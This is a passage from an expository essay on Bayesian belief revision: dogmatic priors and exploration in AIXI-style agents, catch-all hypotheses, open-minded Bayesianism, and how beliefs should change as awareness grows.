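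The divisor, the average evidence per toss, matters much more. If the coin's true probability of heads is 0.501, each toss yields about two millionths of a nat on average, so overcoming prior odds of a million to one takes about seven million tosses, which is more than a year at the same pace. An agent that will see only a thousand tosses can't overcome that prior, although an agent with enough time can.

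### Evidence that fits both hypotheses

An agent that gives the alternatives to its frame probability zero can never come to believe them, as the last section proved. Evidence also can't favour an alternative that predicts the same data as the frame, whatever its prior. Suppose the engineer has the replay on her list, and replayed readings look exactly like live ones. Every string of readings is then equally probable on both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and D is zero. Whether she starts by giving the replay a probability of one in a million or one half, a million readings will leave that probability unchanged. Checking the last digits helped her earlier only because she expected a live gauge and a looping one to produce different patterns. A cheap mechanical dial on the same boiler would also help, since the dial would move with the pressure and a replayed reading wouldn't.

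Evidence can fit a theory so well that it stops bearing on whether the theory is true. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, gives the example of the book behind the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, which purports to transcribe a murderer's psychotherapy. The case follows Freud's theory so perfectly that a reader who knows the theory stops believing the transcripts are genuine. Once the reader thinks somebody made them up, the transcripts are about as probable if Freud was wrong as if he was right, so the probability of the theory barely changes.

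### Explaining away a failed prediction

The physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that experiments never test a hypothesis by itself. Astronomers who test a theory of gravity also rely on assumptions about their telescopes and about which bodies exist, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the failure doesn't identify which.

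Bayes' theorem determines how much a failed prediction lowers the probability of each hypothesis behind it. Suppose a core theory has probability 0.9, an auxiliary hypothesis has probability 0.6, and the two are independent. Suppose also that an observation refutes their conjunction, and that the other three combinations of their truth and falsity predict it equally well.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
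| Core true, auxiliary true | 0.54 | 0 |
| Core true, auxiliary false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Core false, auxiliary true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Both false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The core theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.78, and the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.13.

The imbalance can be much greater. Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for a slow acceleration in the moon's observed motion, and astronomers counted this as a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, and the same data now contradicted the theory. Astronomers treated the conflict as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the earth's rotation were negligible. Dorling reconstructs their reasoning with the same priors as before, but here most rivals to Newton's theory couldn't explain the acceleration either. He guesses that rivals which could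 explain it without giving up the auxiliary had only 2 per cent of the rivals' total probability. The probability of Newton's theory then falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

The auxiliary can lose most of its probability even when it starts out more probable than the theory. If the priors are swapped, so that the theory starts at 0.6 and the auxiliary at 0.9, they end at 0.56 and 0.07. How well the rivals explain the failure matters more than which assumption was more probable at the start. The 2 per cent is Dorling's own estimate of nineteenth-century opinion, though he thinks it is generous.

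Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, uses this kind of analysis to argue that people who keep a belief after a failed prediction may be reasoning correctly. A strong prior for the central belief, together with auxiliary hypotheses that would explain the failure, is enough to produce this resistance, which psychologists often attribute to bias or wishful thinking.

His argument depends on what he calls the consistency assumption, that if the core is true and the auxiliary false, the observed result was bound to happen. He derives it from two features of people's everyday theories. People consider only a few explanations at a time, and they prefer those that make the outcome nearly certain. He cites an experiment in which four-year-olds saw a cause work only some of the time and inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

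The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the result has a probability of only 0.1 when the auxiliary is false, whether or not the core is true, but is still certain when the auxiliary is true and the core is false. The four products are then 0, 0.036, 0.06 and 0.004. The core's probability falls to 0.36 and the auxiliary's stays at 0.6. Blaming an auxiliary protects a theory only if the result is about as probable when the auxiliary is false as it is under the theory's rivals.

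A reasonable explanation for a theory's failed prediction can still be false. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept Newton's theory and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and astronomers found Neptune there. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. Gershman notes that Le Verrier died convinced Vulcan existed, and that many astronomers reported seeing it. General relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

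One failed prediction is rarely decisive, so the effect of a long series of failures matters more. Suppose the core theory fails test after test, and its rivals predict each result. If the core is true, it can fail a test only when that test's auxiliary is false. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds on the core by the probability that the auxiliary is false, given that the core is true and the earlier tests failed. If the core starts with a probability of 0.9, its probability after the series depends on what the agent thinks about the auxiliaries.

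| The agent's view of the auxiliaries | After 1 failure | After 3 | After 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new, independent one each time, each with probability 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.001 | 0 |
| All equally reliable, but it has no idea how reliable | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0 |
| The first has probability 0.6, and each later one has half the probability of the one before | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
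| The same one every time | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Fresh auxiliaries do not protect the core for long, since ten failures bring its odds down to about one in a thousand. An agent that learns from each failure how unreliable its auxiliaries are needs about 9,000 failures to reach the same odds, because by Laplace's rule its odds after n failures are 9/(n + 1). In the last two rows the core survives any number of failures. If the auxiliaries are never certain, the core's probability goes to zero exactly when their successive probabilities, each calculated on the supposition that the core is true, add up to infinity. The series 0.6 + 0.6 + … adds up to infinity, and so does 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, though much more slowly. But 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.15 + … never exceeds 1.2. When the sum is finite, the agent takes each new failure mainly as evidence that its tests are worthless.

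### The dogmatic prior

An agent that chooses its actions also chooses much of its evidence. The engineer could expose a replay by venting some steam and watching whether the gauge responds. If she believes that venting would burst the boiler, she won't do it, so she won't learn whether the gauge is showing a replay or whether she was right about the boiler.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved a theorem about this predicament for AIXI, the theoretical agent with a prior like Solomonoff's. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize its expected total future reward, with later rewards counting for less. The total is scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1 and the worst 0.

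Choose any computable policy π, meaning a rule that a computer could follow for picking the next action from the history so far. It can be as foolish as you like. Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) be an ordinary universal mixture, which gives every computable environment some positive weight. Now define a further environment ν (nu). As long as the agent follows π, ν produces observations and rewards exactly as ξ does. After the first departure from π, it pays zero for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell. For a small positive number ε, the dogmatic prior is the mixture

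ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ.

The two weights don't add up to 1. The mathematics allows this, and only their ratio, 1 to ε, matters here.

Suppose the agent has followed π through some history h. Both parts of the mixture gave that history the same probability, ξ(h), so the posterior weight of ν is

½ ξ(h) / [½ ξ(h) + (ε/2) ξ(h)] = 1/(1 + ε).

The two parts differ only in what happens after the agent departs from π, so the history up to that point cancels out when their probabilities are compared. However long the agent follows π, it learns nothing about whether ν is the true environment.

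If the agent departs from π, it believes it will get no reward with probability 1/(1 + ε) and a reward of at most 1 with probability ε/(1 + ε). Its expected reward from departing is therefore at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. If the agent expects more than ε from following π, following π is its only optimal choice. It will depart only if it expects almost no reward from following π.

With ε = 0.01, the feared environment has a posterior weight of 1/1.01, or about 99 per cent, and departing from π has an expected value of at most 0.0099. If the expected value of following π is 0.02, or 2 per cent of the maximum reward, the agent keeps following it, even if another policy would actually earn the maximum forever. If the expected value of π falls to 0.005, and another policy has an expected value of 0.9 under the ordinary part of the prior, switching is worth 0.9 × 0.0099, or about 0.0089,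 and the agent switches.

This prior gives positive probability to every computable environment, so it obeys Cromwell's rule over a hypothesis space about as wide as anyone has proposed. Its bias is also small by the usual measure, since for ε = 0.01 the biased universal computer can simulate the ordinary one with at most seven extra bits of program. With enough data, a predictor that only observes would overcome such a bias, but an agent that acts may never do so. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI learns to predict the consequences of its own policy correctly, so its forecasts can be excellent while its beliefs about everything it avoids stay wrong.

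*AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) describes a simple simulated world in which this could easily happen. The agent moves around a grid where some squares may be traps it can never leave, and it can tell a trap from an empty square only by stepping on it. An agent almost certain that all the neighbouring squares were traps would have good reason to stay where it was, so it would never find out if they were empty.

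Something similar can happen without a rigged prior. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe a choice between two actions. One always gives a reward of 1/2. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never coming and 1/4 to it having already come, and spreads the remaining 1/4 over later dates. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's.

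At the start, trying the uncertain action once and giving up if it fails is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than the safe 0.5, so the agent should experiment. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes has risen to 102/103. A further try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again and won't find out if the action starts yielding reward at step 200.

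Leike cites a general theorem of this kind by Laurent Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect". For any prior that gives every computable environment positive probability, there is an environment in which a Bayesian agent with that prior eventually settles for its current strategy and misses something much better.

### Exploring, and what it can cost

The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. An agent called BayesExp explores in bursts. Whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, it stops pursuing reward for a while and acts to learn as much as possible. The threshold shrinks over time.

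In Thompson sampling, which is simpler, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, acts for a stretch as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. With the dogmatic prior and ε = 0.01, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary part of the mixture. Eventually the best policy for such a draw departs from π. If the agent then receives any reward above zero, it has refuted ν, because ν gave that event probability zero. Leike proves that if the prior gives positive probability to every environment in a countable class that includes the true one, the expected gap between a Thompson sampler's future reward and the most it could get from its current position shrinks to zero.

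Exploration can lose a lot of reward even when no action is dangerous. In one of Leike's examples, an agent chooses among 101 slot-machine arms. The first always pays 0.99, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. The Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the first arm. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 arms on average before it finds the best one, which pays only 0.01 more per pull than the first.

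A more serious problem is that an agent's performance is judged only "from its current position", so an agent in an inescapable trap counts as a success if no agent could do better from there. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent, in their sense, no longer has any real opportunity to bring about its own destruction, which would be a severe loss of powers for an agent acting in the world. The proof assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever.

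The reasoning is easiest to follow for the strongest form of the guarantee. However often the agent has taken an action, such as jumping off a cliff, some computable environment fits its whole history and would give the maximum reward for ever if it took that action once more. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it can't stop trying the action. If each attempt carries at least a one per cent chance of destruction, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most 0.99ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

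Exploration is much more attractive when mistakes can be undone. Leike shows that the average reward per step that an agent forgoes by using Thompson sampling tends to zero if the agent can always recover most of what it lost and its discounting of the future meets some conditions. Much of the research on trial-and-error learning assumes that every state can be reached from every other. Cohen and colleagues object that this assumption rules out real danger, and that methods built on it may fail catastrophically where it doesn't hold.

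One proposal is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often the more it expects to learn from what the mentor does. In the limit, it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops handing over control. But it isn't guaranteed to do better than the mentor, and the proof requires that the mentor's actual policy be among those the agent considers possible. Whoever sets this up must also trust the mentor to stay clear of the dangers that the agent is supposed to avoid.

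### A test for any prior, and when to seal one on purpose

We can test whether a prior is mild by comparing the assumption it favours with a specific rival. We first calculate how many observations it would take to bring the two to even odds if the rival were true. We then ask whether the agent will ever make those observations, given how it will act while it believes the assumption.

| Assumption and rival | Prior odds for the assumption | Observations needed | Will the agent make them? |
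|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, or 0.6 heads | 1,000,000 to 1 | About 690 tosses | Yes, if it keeps tossing |
| Live gauge, or a perfect replay, judged by readings alone | 99 to 1 | No number is enough | – |
| Live gauge, or a six-hour loop, judged by last digits | 99 to 1 | One check of four digits | Only if it keeps a log |
| Departing from π leads to hell, or it doesn't | 100 to 1 | One reward above zero after a departure | Not while π promises more than 0.01 |

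The prior with the longest odds is the mild one, because evidence can overcome it. A single observation could overturn the dogmatic prior, but the agent won't make that observation, so the prior stays in place. The test requires a named rival hypothesis, so it can't show that a prior is mild towards possibilities nobody has thought of.

Failing the test isn't always a fault. The cat paper describes how one of its authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. Cohen and colleagues call it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring once the risk outweighs what it might learn. Researchers can also have good reason to protect some assumptions from contrary evidence. The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that a scientific research programme shields a hard core of central claims behind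 a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. Le Verrier probably would not have calculated the position of Neptune if he had given up Newton's theory at the first discrepancy.

If testing an assumption is too dangerous to allow, it is usually better to restrict the agent's actions and leave its probabilities alone. The boy can refuse to jump and still become surer that he can't fly by watching what happens to other heavy things. If an accident made an agent with a dogmatic prior deviate from its policy and the rewards continued, it would immediately stop expecting deviation to be harmful. Neither the boy nor the agent could learn this way from a prior of zero. But the restriction has to be a firm rule, because an agent that weighs every risk afresh may still jump if it thinks the prize is large enough.

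## The hypothesis that none of the others is true

An agent can set aside some probability for possibilities it hasn't thought of. The engineer, for instance, could add a third row to her table, "neither of these", and give it a probability of 0.01. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis. It is true if none of the specific hypotheses listed is true, so adding it makes the list cover every case, as Bayes' theorem requires.

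The name comes from the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who used it in his long 1970 essay *Scientific Inference*. He called the essay's central principle the tempering condition. He later restated it in *Vindication* as the requirement that any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of acceptance by the end of the investigation. A theory proposed next year can meet this condition only if today's theories don't already have all the probability.

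*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) quotes John Earman's description of the catch-all as a "well" from which new theories draw their initial probabilities. If the engineer thinks of the replay after all, she can move 0.008 from the catch-all to "replaying" and leave 0.002 for whatever else she has missed. The check on the last digits then works much as before.

Earman worried that the probability reserved for new theories would run low. If each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth starts with about a thousandth of the original reserve. This is less serious than it sounds, because the evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against a theory. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.6, ten halvings add about 345 tosses to the number needed.

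### What does "something else" predict?

A catch-all is harder to update than to add. Bayes' theorem requires a likelihood for every hypothesis on the list, so the engineer has to decide how probable a high reading is if neither of her explanations is right.

An example from Wenmackers and Romeijn shows how much depends on this. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each one for Salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that the strips are always accurate, and that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. All five strips turn positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one.

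Suppose her priors were 0.45 for each kind of kitchen and 0.1 for the catch-all. Her conclusion depends on the likelihood she gives the catch-all.

| Probability of five positives if the catch-all is true | Posterior of "careless" | Posterior of the catch-all | Odds of "careless" to "careful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 0.07% | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 0.00032 | 82% | 18% | 3.2 million to 1 |
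| 0.031 (as for five coin tosses) | 4.4% | 95.6% | 3.2 million to 1 |
| 1 | 0.14% | 99.86% | 3.2 million to 1 |

The last column is constant because the odds between two named hypotheses depend only on their own priors and likelihoods. But the inspector came to find out whether the kitchen is careless, and the probability that it is ranges from near certainty to about one in 700.

The definition of the catch-all doesn't tell her which row to use. Its likelihood is an average over all the hypotheses inside it, weighted by their probabilities, and she hasn't listed those hypotheses. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, writes of the "utter intractability" of this likelihood. The catch-all may well contain a brilliant future theory that makes the evidence certain, but without a weight for that theory she can't infer anything about the average. Salmon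 thinks that estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science.

His remedy is to leave out the catch-all and compare theories two at a time, by their odds. He accepts Kuhn's claim that scientists always choose between rival theories and never assess one in isolation, so he thinks scientists need only the odds.

Salmon's own account of nineteenth-century optics shows that the odds between two theories can fail to reveal a problem with both. The wave theory of light explained polarization and the bright spot in the middle of a round object's shadow, and the particle theory had no plausible explanation of the spot. But David Brewster had discovered that some gases block sunlight of a very precise wavelength and let through light of only slightly different wavelengths. Neither theory could explain this, so the discovery hardly changed the odds between them. Someone who followed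 only those odds would have seen the wave theory comfortably ahead and no sign of trouble. With hindsight, Salmon says, the catch-all was "looking very strong at this point". The dark lines in the spectrum that Brewster studied turned out to be connected with the stability of atoms, one of the problems that led physicists to abandon classical physics.

### Unconceived alternatives

The prior of the catch-all is a little easier to argue about than its likelihood. According to Salmon, Shimony thought experience had shown that science is difficult and frustrating, and that we should therefore give fairly low priors to the theories we have and a fairly high one to the catch-all. Salmon adds that scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had conceived of the one that eventually succeeded.

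The philosopher Kyle Stanford built a general argument on this record in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. Scientists have repeatedly failed to think of "unconceived alternatives", theories that fitted their evidence as well as the ones they accepted and that later scientists adopted, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. In Bayesian terms, this is an argument for giving the catch-all a large probability both before and after the evidence is in, since evidence doesn't favour the accepted theories over others that fit it equally well.

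The usual reply is that the record describes earlier scientists, while today's are far more numerous, have better instruments, and have already worked through many of the alternatives their predecessors missed. The record also contains successes. Shimony took several centuries of scientific progress as strong evidence that seriously proposed hypotheses have some chance of being right.

Both sides extrapolate from a tally of old theories to the chances of new ones. The philosopher Paul Teller likewise hoped to show from history alone that seriously proposed hypotheses are more likely than others to be near the truth. In *Vindication*, Shimony objects that such claims are very remote from experimental data. The same objection seems to apply to the pessimists. History is a good reason to reserve substantial probability for the catch-all, but it doesn't determine how much, and it is even less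 help in estimating how probable five positive strips are if the inspector has missed something. Shimony recommended not assigning the catch-all a number.

### Carving out a new hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn turn that recommendation into a formal theory called open-minded Bayesianism. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability assignments to the possible data. "Careful kitchen", for example, is the assignment on which each dish independently has a 1 per cent chance of a positive test. The catch-all is the set of all assignments that no named hypothesis covers. It includes assignments with every other percentage, and those on which one infected dish makes the next more likely.

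Five positive results are so improbable under both of the inspector's hypotheses that she starts to suspect the test strips. If they are contaminated, every test will come out positive whatever is in the food, so her data have a probability of 1 under this new hypothesis. She separates it from the catch-all, which now covers only the remaining possibilities.

Conditionalization has no step for adding a new hypothesis, so Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a second rule. When a hypothesis is added, the probabilities of the old ones must keep the same ratios to one another. Decision theorists call this idea Reverse Bayesianism, and they disagree about it. The rule has two versions, which differ in how they handle the probabilities that the catch-all hypothesis lacks.

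The vocal version writes them as symbols. Let τ be the prior of the catch-all and x the probability it gives to the five positives, and let the two kinds of kitchen share the rest equally. Leaving out the careful kitchen, whose contribution is negligible, the probability of a careless kitchen after the tests is

(1 − τ) × 0.00016 / [(1 − τ) × 0.00016 + τx].

This has no numerical value until someone supplies τ and x, but the ratios between named hypotheses can be calculated without them. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she splits τ into a prior for that hypothesis and a remainder. She treats the split as if she had made it before the first dish, then updates on the evidence she already has. If the three named hypotheses have equal priors, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

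In the silent version, the inspector doesn't mention the catch-all. All her probabilities are conditional on one of her named hypotheses being true. When she adds a new hypothesis, she chooses its current probability p directly and multiplies the probability of each of the others by 1 − p. This is simpler, but the five positives no longer have to affect her choice. She could give contamination a probability of one half without having to notice that this implies a prior of about 1 in 6,250. Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid, in which an agent is silent in ordinary work and vocal whenever she adds a new hypothesis.

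The hybrid also provides an answer to a puzzle that Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once an agent has conditionalized on some evidence, the evidence has probability 1, and conditionalizing on it again changes nothing. It is then hard to see how old evidence could support a theory invented later, though scientists often treat it as doing so. With a backdated prior, the five positives can count heavily for contamination even though the inspector saw them before thinking of contamination.

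Wenmackers and Romeijn admit that an open-minded agent has only conditional beliefs, and they accept this in order to leave room for new theories. This is a real problem for an inspector who must decide whether to close the restaurant, because she can't work out from "if one of my three hypotheses is right, the strips are contaminated" how far to trust the three. Their catch-all also covers only hypotheses that assign new probabilities to a fixed list of observations, so the engineer, whose list has only two entries, can't use hers to form a hypothesis about recurring decimals. Wenmackers and Romeijn describe changes to the list of observations as generally more radical than changes of theory, and leave them for later work.

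### New hypotheses that fit the past too well

If an ordinary Bayesian agent gives the true hypothesis a positive prior, its forecasts will converge on the true probabilities with probability 1, as calculated from the true hypothesis. Theorists call this merging with the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether an open-minded agent also merges with the truth once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. It does if only finitely many hypotheses arrive after that, because the agent is an ordinary Bayesian from the last arrival onwards. They proved that the agent can fail to merge with the truth if hypotheses never stop arriving.

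The silent version fails easily. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, and the agent already has the hypothesis that it does. Every so often somebody proposes a new hypothesis that the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives it a probability of 0.3. Each time, the agent's probability for tails is at least 0.3, when it should be 0.1.

Sterkenburg and de Heide show that a limited reserve doesn't prevent this, although newcomers would have to take smaller and smaller priors. This holds even if the catch-all in the hybrid version has a definite prior that newcomers can't exceed. Their construction works with modest numbers. Suppose the coin is fair, and the agent starts with 0.9 on "fair" and 0.1 in reserve.

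1. After seven tosses, somebody proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those seven results, has a 0.9 chance of heads on the eighth, and is fair from then on.
2. The newcomer takes half the reserve, so its backdated prior is 0.05. It gives the past tosses a probability of 1, while "fair" gives them 1/128.
3. The weights are now 0.05 for the newcomer and 0.9/128, or about 0.007, for "fair". The newcomer leads by about 7 to 1, and the agent's probability of heads on the eighth toss is 0.85.
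4. Seven tosses later, another hypothesis arrives that fits all fourteen results perfectly and takes half of the remaining reserve. It leads all the others together by about 33 to 1.

This can continue forever without using up the reserve, and the agent makes a bad forecast every seven tosses. Earman feared that theories introduced late would start with too little probability to compete, but here they end up with far too much.

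The agent fails even though "fair" keeps its prior of 0.9, because the guarantee that a positive prior is enough holds only if the agent fixes its list of hypotheses before the data come in. Here the list depends on the data, and each new hypothesis gets credit for tosses that the agent had to forecast without it. Sterkenburg and de Heide therefore multiply together the probabilities that the agent actually gave to successive outcomes. They show that its next-toss forecasts merge with the truth if this product never falls below some fixed fraction of the probability that the truth gives to the same sequence. In the coin example, each bad forecast lowers the log of the product by about a third of a nat or more on average, relative to "fair", so the product eventually falls below any such fraction.

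Their repair, the forward-looking version, keeps the limited reserve but gives a new hypothesis the same likelihood on the old data as the agent's own forecasts achieved. The old data then don't count for or against the hypothesis, so it enters with a posterior equal to its prior. In the example, the first new hypothesis would enter at about 0.05 and move the forecast for the eighth toss only to 0.52. The second would move the forecast for the fifteenth toss to about 0.51. The distortions shrink as the reserve does, and Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, once the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent's probabilities for the next outcome converge on the true ones.

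The theorem covers only the next outcome. In this respect it is weaker than the ordinary guarantee, under which a Bayesian's probabilities for all future events, however distant, converge together. Sterkenburg and de Heide conjecture that the stronger form also holds, but have no proof. The theorem also assumes a fixed rule for how data prompt new hypotheses and how the agent assigns them probabilities, though the agent needn't know that rule. This assumption fits a little awkwardly with the idea of unforeseen discoveries. They point out, though, that the data sequences on which an ordinary Bayesian converges also depend on its other hypotheses and their priors.

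A bigger drawback, to my mind an unavoidable one for any rule of this kind, is the loss of old evidence.

When the inspector first considers that her strips might be contaminated, she would have to ignore her five positives and run a new test, perhaps by dipping a strip in clean water. Astronomers had known about the oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades, so it would have given general relativity no support. Sterkenburg and de Heide regard this neutral treatment of old data as an advantage, and it is one when somebody has tailored a hypothesis to fit the data. But the rule also denies support to a theory that explains old data without any tailoring.

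### Splitting a possibility already on the list

Wenmackers and Romeijn alter the standard theory to make room for new hypotheses. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson (2024) argues that the theory needs no alteration. Awareness growth means coming to consider a possibility one had not considered before. In her example, someone who has never heard of short stories receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. She uses "orthodox" Bayesianism to mean the view that rational degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, change by conditionalization, and range over a fixed space that covers everything that could be the case. She sets out the argument against this view as follows.

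1. Orthodox Bayesianism must be able to describe someone who becomes aware of a possibility, such as short stories, that is incompatible with all those they had in mind.
2. To do so, it needs a catch-all.
3. Any theory that needs a catch-all is unacceptable.
4. Orthodox Bayesianism is therefore unacceptable.

De Canson accepts the first premise and rejects the third. Defenders of the third premise argue that nobody understands what a catch-all hypothesis means, that a claim nobody understands can't have a principled probability, and that a theory should do without such claims. She disputes each step.

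It is hard to say in what sense we understand "novel" but not "neither a novel nor poems". The recipient can't list every book that fits either description, but can recognize a book that is neither a novel nor poems on seeing it, and can point to the nearest one as an example. Someone who knows no physics and hears that the candidates for a fundamental theory are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands those two no better than "something else".

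We can also know something about a catch-all without knowing what it contains. If the giver loves experimental literature, the book is probably something less ordinary than a novel or a poetry collection. A physicist who knows how many successful theories were later abandoned has grounds to expect the same of the present ones. Finally, many named hypotheses are also hard to assign probabilities to, and the difficulty is a matter of degree. Banning all such hypotheses would rule out much of what Bayesians study.

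De Canson accepts the second premise too, but thinks that people misunderstand the reason for it. She argues that the agent already needs the catch-all, whereas the usual view is that it is there in case the agent later thinks of something new. On the orthodox theory, anyone who can consider a claim can also consider its denial, and "neither a novel nor poems" is the denial of "a novel or poems", just as "it won't rain" is the denial of "it will rain".

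When the recipient learns about short stories, "neither" divides into "short stories" and "something else still". The same happens when someone who has always treated poetry as one category learns to tell prose poems from verse. In both cases the agent draws a finer distinction within the same space and keeps all the old propositions. De Canson calls this the refinement view.

This is a simple and persuasive description of what changes when someone has a new idea. It leaves open how much probability the old possibility had and how the agent should divide it between the new parts. On the engineer's original table, "neither accurate nor reading high" had probability zero, so every part of it would also have probability zero.

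The likelihoods also remain a problem. De Canson's examples show that we can sometimes judge how probable a catch-all is, but Salmon's complaint was about how probable it makes the evidence. Knowing that her colleagues' tests had often misled them would help the inspector choose a prior for the catch-all much more than it would help her choose a row of the table. In de Canson's defence, Salmon's own history includes a named theory with the same problem. If the earth circles the sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, and astronomers saw no such shift. Copernicus's supporters could explain this by putting the stars enormously far away, but Salmon thinks that before Newton there was no reasonable way to say how probable the missing shift was on their theory. The catch-all's likelihood may differ from this case only in degree, though in the inspector's example the difference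 is large enough to determine the answer.

De Canson raises the most direct objection to the refinement view herself. Suppose the recipient is convinced that every possible book is either a novel or a collection of poems. There is then no "neither" possibility to split, and learning about short stories seems to add a new possibility to the space. She replies that such a person has mistaken a claim that could be false for one that couldn't. Orthodox Bayesianism already has trouble with such mistakes, because it requires people to recognize every necessary truth and every logical relation among their beliefs. Philosophers call this the problem of logical omniscience, and in her view awareness growth adds no new difficulty to it.

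This is a fair defence of the orthodox theory as an ideal of rationality, but it is less help to an agent whose list is incomplete, like the engineer with her original two rows.

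## How beliefs should change when a new possibility comes to mind

After her first high reading, the engineer gave "accurate" a probability of 0.6 and "reads high" 0.4. Now she thinks of the replay possibility. She can't use conditionalization to revise her probabilities because she has observed nothing new, and her two-row table has no "neither" row whose probability she could divide. She needs a rule that connects her old probabilities to new ones that cover a larger set of possibilities.

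In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without first gathering more evidence or reflecting further. By this standard, early industrialists were unaware of a global greenhouse effect because it was unknown to the science of their day. Someone choosing a career can also be unaware of its health risks because they have slipped her mind. Steele and Stefánsson treat the two cases alike because both kinds of unawareness affect the decision in the same way.

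### Splitting and adding

Awareness can grow by refinement, which splits a possibility the agent already considers, or by expansion, which adds one incompatible with all of those. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate both with a film-goer who wonders what the local cinema is showing. She has considered two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, giving four combinations. If she realizes that the language may be easy or difficult, each combination splits in two. Realizing instead that the film could be a drama adds two combinations, French drama and German drama.

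The possibility of a replay expands the engineer's table, because both of her rows implied that the gauge was live. De Canson would say that it refines a catch-all hypothesis. Steele and Stefánsson reply that an agent who doesn't suspect she is missing anything needn't have a catch-all to refine.

The engineer had not thought of the replay, which is different from giving it probability zero. Quiggin (2016) shows in *Dynamic awareness and zero probability beliefs* that if she had given it probability zero, Bayes' rule would let her become aware of it only after she observed something she considered impossible. In fact she can think of it over lunch, without any such observation. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, adds that the two also lead to different behaviour. An agent who gives a replay probability zero is certain that there isn't one and would bet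 everything she owns against it, while an agent who has never thought of a replay disregards what a bet would pay whether or not there is one.

### The unawareness theorem

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of states, each of which specifies everything relevant, including what the agent knows. An event is a set of states. In *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed that such a model can't describe an unaware agent if the model meets some natural-looking conditions. One version of the argument has four premises.

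1. Plausibility: if the agent is unaware of an event, she doesn't know it, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
2. KU-introspection: she never knows, of a particular event, that she is unaware of it.
3. AU-introspection: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.
4. Necessitation: she knows whatever is true in every state.

Let K(E) be the set of states in which she knows E, U(E) the set in which she is unaware of E, and S the set of all states, with ¬ for "not". Then

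U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

If the engineer is unaware of the replay in some state, then by the third premise she is also unaware of that unawareness. By the first premise, she therefore doesn't know that she doesn't know she is unaware of the replay. But by the second premise, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of the replay" is true in every state, so by the fourth she does know it. This is a contradiction, so no such state exists.

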